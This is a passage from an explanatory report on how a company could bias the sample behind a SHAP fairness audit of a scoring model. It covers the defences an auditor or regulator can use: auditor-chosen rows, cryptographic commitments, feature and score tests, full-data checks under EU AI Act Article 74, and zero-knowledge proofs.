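In the two-input example, the company could no longer send only type A men. About half of the men drawn would be type B, and the auditor's estimate for sex would fall between −0.47 and −0.43 about 95% of the time. The safeguard does not reduce privacy, because the company discloses as many records as before and the auditor needs row numbers, not names. However, the auditor should draw the row numbers only after receiving the list. If the company could predict them, for instance because the auditor always uses the same random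 seed, it could put favourable records in those rows.

A matching score does not prove that a record belongs to its row. All men in the example score 0.8, so the company could supply a type A man's record when the auditor asks for a type B man's. Where scores differ, it could invent a record and adjust it until the model returned the listed score.

A cryptographic commitment, a short code that the company computes from a record and a random number, would prevent such substitutions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a commitment reveals nothing about its content, yet the company cannot feasibly match it to different content later. If the company sends one code per row with the list of scores, it has to commit to every record before it learns which ones the auditor wants.

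Commitments do not help if the company rigged the full dataset before it produced the list, for example by deleting most type B men. The auditor could then sample correctly and still get misleading data. To detect this, the auditor would need an outside source, such as a random selection of the original application forms.

### Comparing features as well as scores

The sample of type A men passes both tests of scores, but comparing its features with those of the full group would expose it. Type A men make up 50% of the full group and 100% of the sample, whereas they would make up between 43% and 57% of a random sample of 200 about 95% of the time. If the company limited them to 57% of its sample to avoid suspicion, sex would get an attribution of about −0.43, close to the true −0.45.

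For this check, the auditor needs only the number of men of each type in the full group. These counts reveal much less than full records. But the company supplies them and could falsify them, so the auditor should compare them with outside figures where possible.

An auditor who compares one feature at a time can also miss a biased sample. Suppose the men also differ by region, with a quarter of them in each combination of type A or B and north or south. A sample of only northern type A men and southern type B men can have the right share of each type and each region but leave out half the combinations. If sex affects the scores of the missing men most, the sample hides that effect. The auditor could ask for counts of each combination, but a detailed table may reveal who people are if some cells contain only one or two of them.

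Additional comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. The Communities dataset has 98 features, so testing each one in both groups would take 196 tests. A Bonferroni correction would keep the overall significance level at 5% by lowering the level for each test to about 0.026%, which would make small shifts harder to detect.

A company that knows which features the auditor will compare can include those features in the penalty it uses to choose its sample, much as Fukuchi and colleagues kept the features of their samples close to those of the full data. The auditor can make this harder by deciding which counts to request only after receiving the sample. The experiments do not show how much of the reduction in amplitude would remain if the auditor compared features.

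### Larger samples and standard errors

An auditor who draws the sample should report a standard error with the attribution. Ordinary SHAP output is enough to estimate one. With women in the foreground, SHAP returns an attribution to sex for each woman, averaged over the sampled men. The standard deviation of these attributions estimates σ_F. Running SHAP again with the groups swapped provides the values needed to estimate σ_B.

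The auditor should not use the formula in the paper's own appendix, Proposition B.1, which appears to give only half the correct figure. Laberge and colleagues derive it from a theorem for samples of sizes N and M, where N makes up a share p of the total. In the theorem, the standard error is

(1/√(N + M)) · √(σ_F²/p + σ_B²/(1 − p))

With N = M and p = ½, this becomes (1/√(2M)) · √(2σ_F² + 2σ_B²), which simplifies to √((σ_F² + σ_B²)/M). The proposition has an extra factor of one half, so an auditor who used it would report "95%" intervals that contain the true value only about 67% of the time. The attack does not use the proposition's formula, so the error does not affect the experimental results.

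The standard error also helps the auditor decide how many records to request. In the two-input example, a margin of ±0.02 requires a sample of about 216 men, and a margin of ±0.01 requires about 864. Halving the margin therefore means disclosing four times as many records.

None of this helps if the company picks the records. Asking for repeated samples would not help either, because the company can draw them all with the same biased weights, and their close agreement would look like confirmation.

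A larger sample limits the company once it covers much of the group, provided that every record is distinct. Half of the men in the example are type A, so a sample of half the men can still consist entirely of type A. A sample of three-quarters of the men must be at least one-third type B, which raises the smallest amplitude the company can achieve for sex from 0.30 to 0.40. The limit depends on the share of the group sampled rather than the number of records, so a sample of 200 from a group of 20,000, which covers only 1%, leaves the company almost complete freedom.

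Larger samples also make the auditor's tests more sensitive. Going from 200 to 800 records per group would halve the largest difference in shares that can pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, from about 0.16 to 0.08. Both benefits require the company to disclose many more full records, which sampling was meant to avoid.

### Checking the sample against the full data

A body with access to the full data can test a sample much more thoroughly. The main evidence on how well this works comes from Lafargue and colleagues, who study a scenario with a company, an auditor, and a supervisory authority, such as a banking supervisor or a court-appointed expert.

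Their study concerns the disparate impact ratio, not SHAP. This is the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, and its usual minimum is 0.8. The table shows the highest ratios that passed all seven of the authority's tests.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
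| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud (simulated) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Doubling the sample from a tenth to a fifth of the data lowered the highest undetected ratio on every dataset, but three of the seven datasets still reached the 0.8 threshold. Even the smaller samples, with 500 records for Adult and 2,000 for the others, were larger than those in the SHAP experiments, which used 200 records per group.

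The authority applied a strict rule that treated a sample as manipulated if any one of seven tests rejected it at the 5% level, which could flag up to 35% of honest samples. But the company knew the tests and could draw 100 samples for each target ratio, then keep the best one that passed. "Undetected" therefore means that at least one of the 100 samples passed. The original stealthily biased sampling method did much worse when Lafargue and colleagues tried it on Adult, with only 5 of its 10,000 samples passing all seven tests.

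Invented records were especially easy to detect with access to the full data. Some of the manipulation methods altered people's features instead of selecting among real people. On three datasets, these methods produced no undetected improvement, because tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, always rejected their samples. The divergence becomes infinite when a sample contains a record that the full data lacks.

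These ratios do not show how far a company could reduce a SHAP attribution under the same tests. The attack on SHAP does not have to change the share of favourable decisions, so it can bias the sample further before a test of outputs detects it. How far it can go before a test of features detects it depends on how the coefficients vary with the features in each dataset.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors not let the company choose the sample freely, and that they remain able to inspect the full data or request more samples. They also recommend combining several tests and requiring large samples, which they consider the most effective practical limit on manipulation.

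However, it is simpler for an authority with the full data to draw a random sample itself than to test the company's. It can pass that sample to the auditor, who then sees no more records than before. The main privacy drawback is that the authority has access to everyone's data, so it needs secure systems and a duty of confidentiality.

### Whether a ban would be enough

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, question the attack's practical importance, noting that biased sampling can count as an "explicit manipulation" and "may be prohibited". A company caught doing this could then face penalties, and its employees might refuse to take part.

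But a ban deters only if someone can detect violations. Every record in a biased sample is genuine, and a company could blame an unusual sample on chance. The auditor can make the ban easier to enforce by requiring a signed statement of how the company drew the sample, or by choosing the rows itself. If the auditor chooses the rows and the company sends a different record, the company can't blame chance, and a commitment would prove the substitution.

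Besides controlling the rows, the auditor must control how the company prepares the data. Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary choices, such as grouping ages into ranges, can greatly change a feature's SHAP importance. The auditor must also make sure that the scores it receives are the model's real outputs. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) hid a model's reliance on a protected feature by tampering with its reported outputs.

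### Access under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some authorities have a legal right to the data that an auditor in this scenario lacks. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act in each member state have full access to the training, validation and testing datasets that providers used to develop high-risk AI systems. The access can be remote, must be relevant and limited to what the authorities' tasks require, and is subject to confidentiality obligations. For AI systems that banks and other regulated financial institutions use in their financial services, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

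Access to source code has stricter conditions. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and that tests based on the provider's data and documentation have not settled the question. An authority that only wants to check a SHAP sample would rarely need the code, because the full data and the ability to query the model are enough.

Article 74 gives these rights to public authorities, not to private auditors hired by a company. It covers the data used to develop the system, which may differ from the data on people the system later scores. A private auditor would have to secure equivalent access in its contract.

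According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, including Article 74. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the right to data on high-risk systems probably has little practical effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also reports that several member states had yet to appoint the necessary authorities.

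The regulation that postponed these dates, published on EUR-Lex, also gives the Commission's AI Office the Article 74 powers for certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy data and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading information. Those fines might apply to a company that presents a biased sample as random, but the AI Office would first have to discover the bias.

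### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography might let an auditor verify an explanation without seeing the company's model or full data. The main tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the company could prove that it computed an attribution correctly from a model and dataset it had committed to.

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system for LIME, another explanation method. LIME generates artificial points around one person's record and fits a simple model to the scores that the company's model gives them. The company commits to its model in advance and then proves that it followed the LIME procedure. For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

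The company also cannot choose the artificial points, because it commits to one random number before the customer supplies another, and the sum of the two determines the points. The same technique could select rows from a committed dataset in a SHAP audit, so that neither side controls the sample. The company could then prove the attribution without disclosing any records, which would remove the main privacy risk of a larger sample.

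However, a SHAP audit would require far more computation than ExpProof, which explains one prediction at a time. With 200 people per group and ten features, the exact SHAP calculation involves up to 41 million model evaluations, and the company would have to prove that all of them were correct.

*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) does not require a specific dataset, so no one has to choose a sample. It proves a fairness measure from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. But the measure does not divide a disparity among features, so it cannot replace SHAP in the audit. Someone would also need to check that the summary information is accurate.

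A valid proof can still mislead an auditor if the company selected the data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to manipulated data. Many such schemes certify a model's behaviour only on the audit dataset, so a company that knows this dataset in advance can prepare a model that behaves well on it and badly elsewhere. Luck and colleagues therefore require fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data. A cryptographic version of SHAP would have the same weakness if the company chose the background. In the two-input example, a valid proof using only type A men as the background would certify an attribution of −0.30 for sex.
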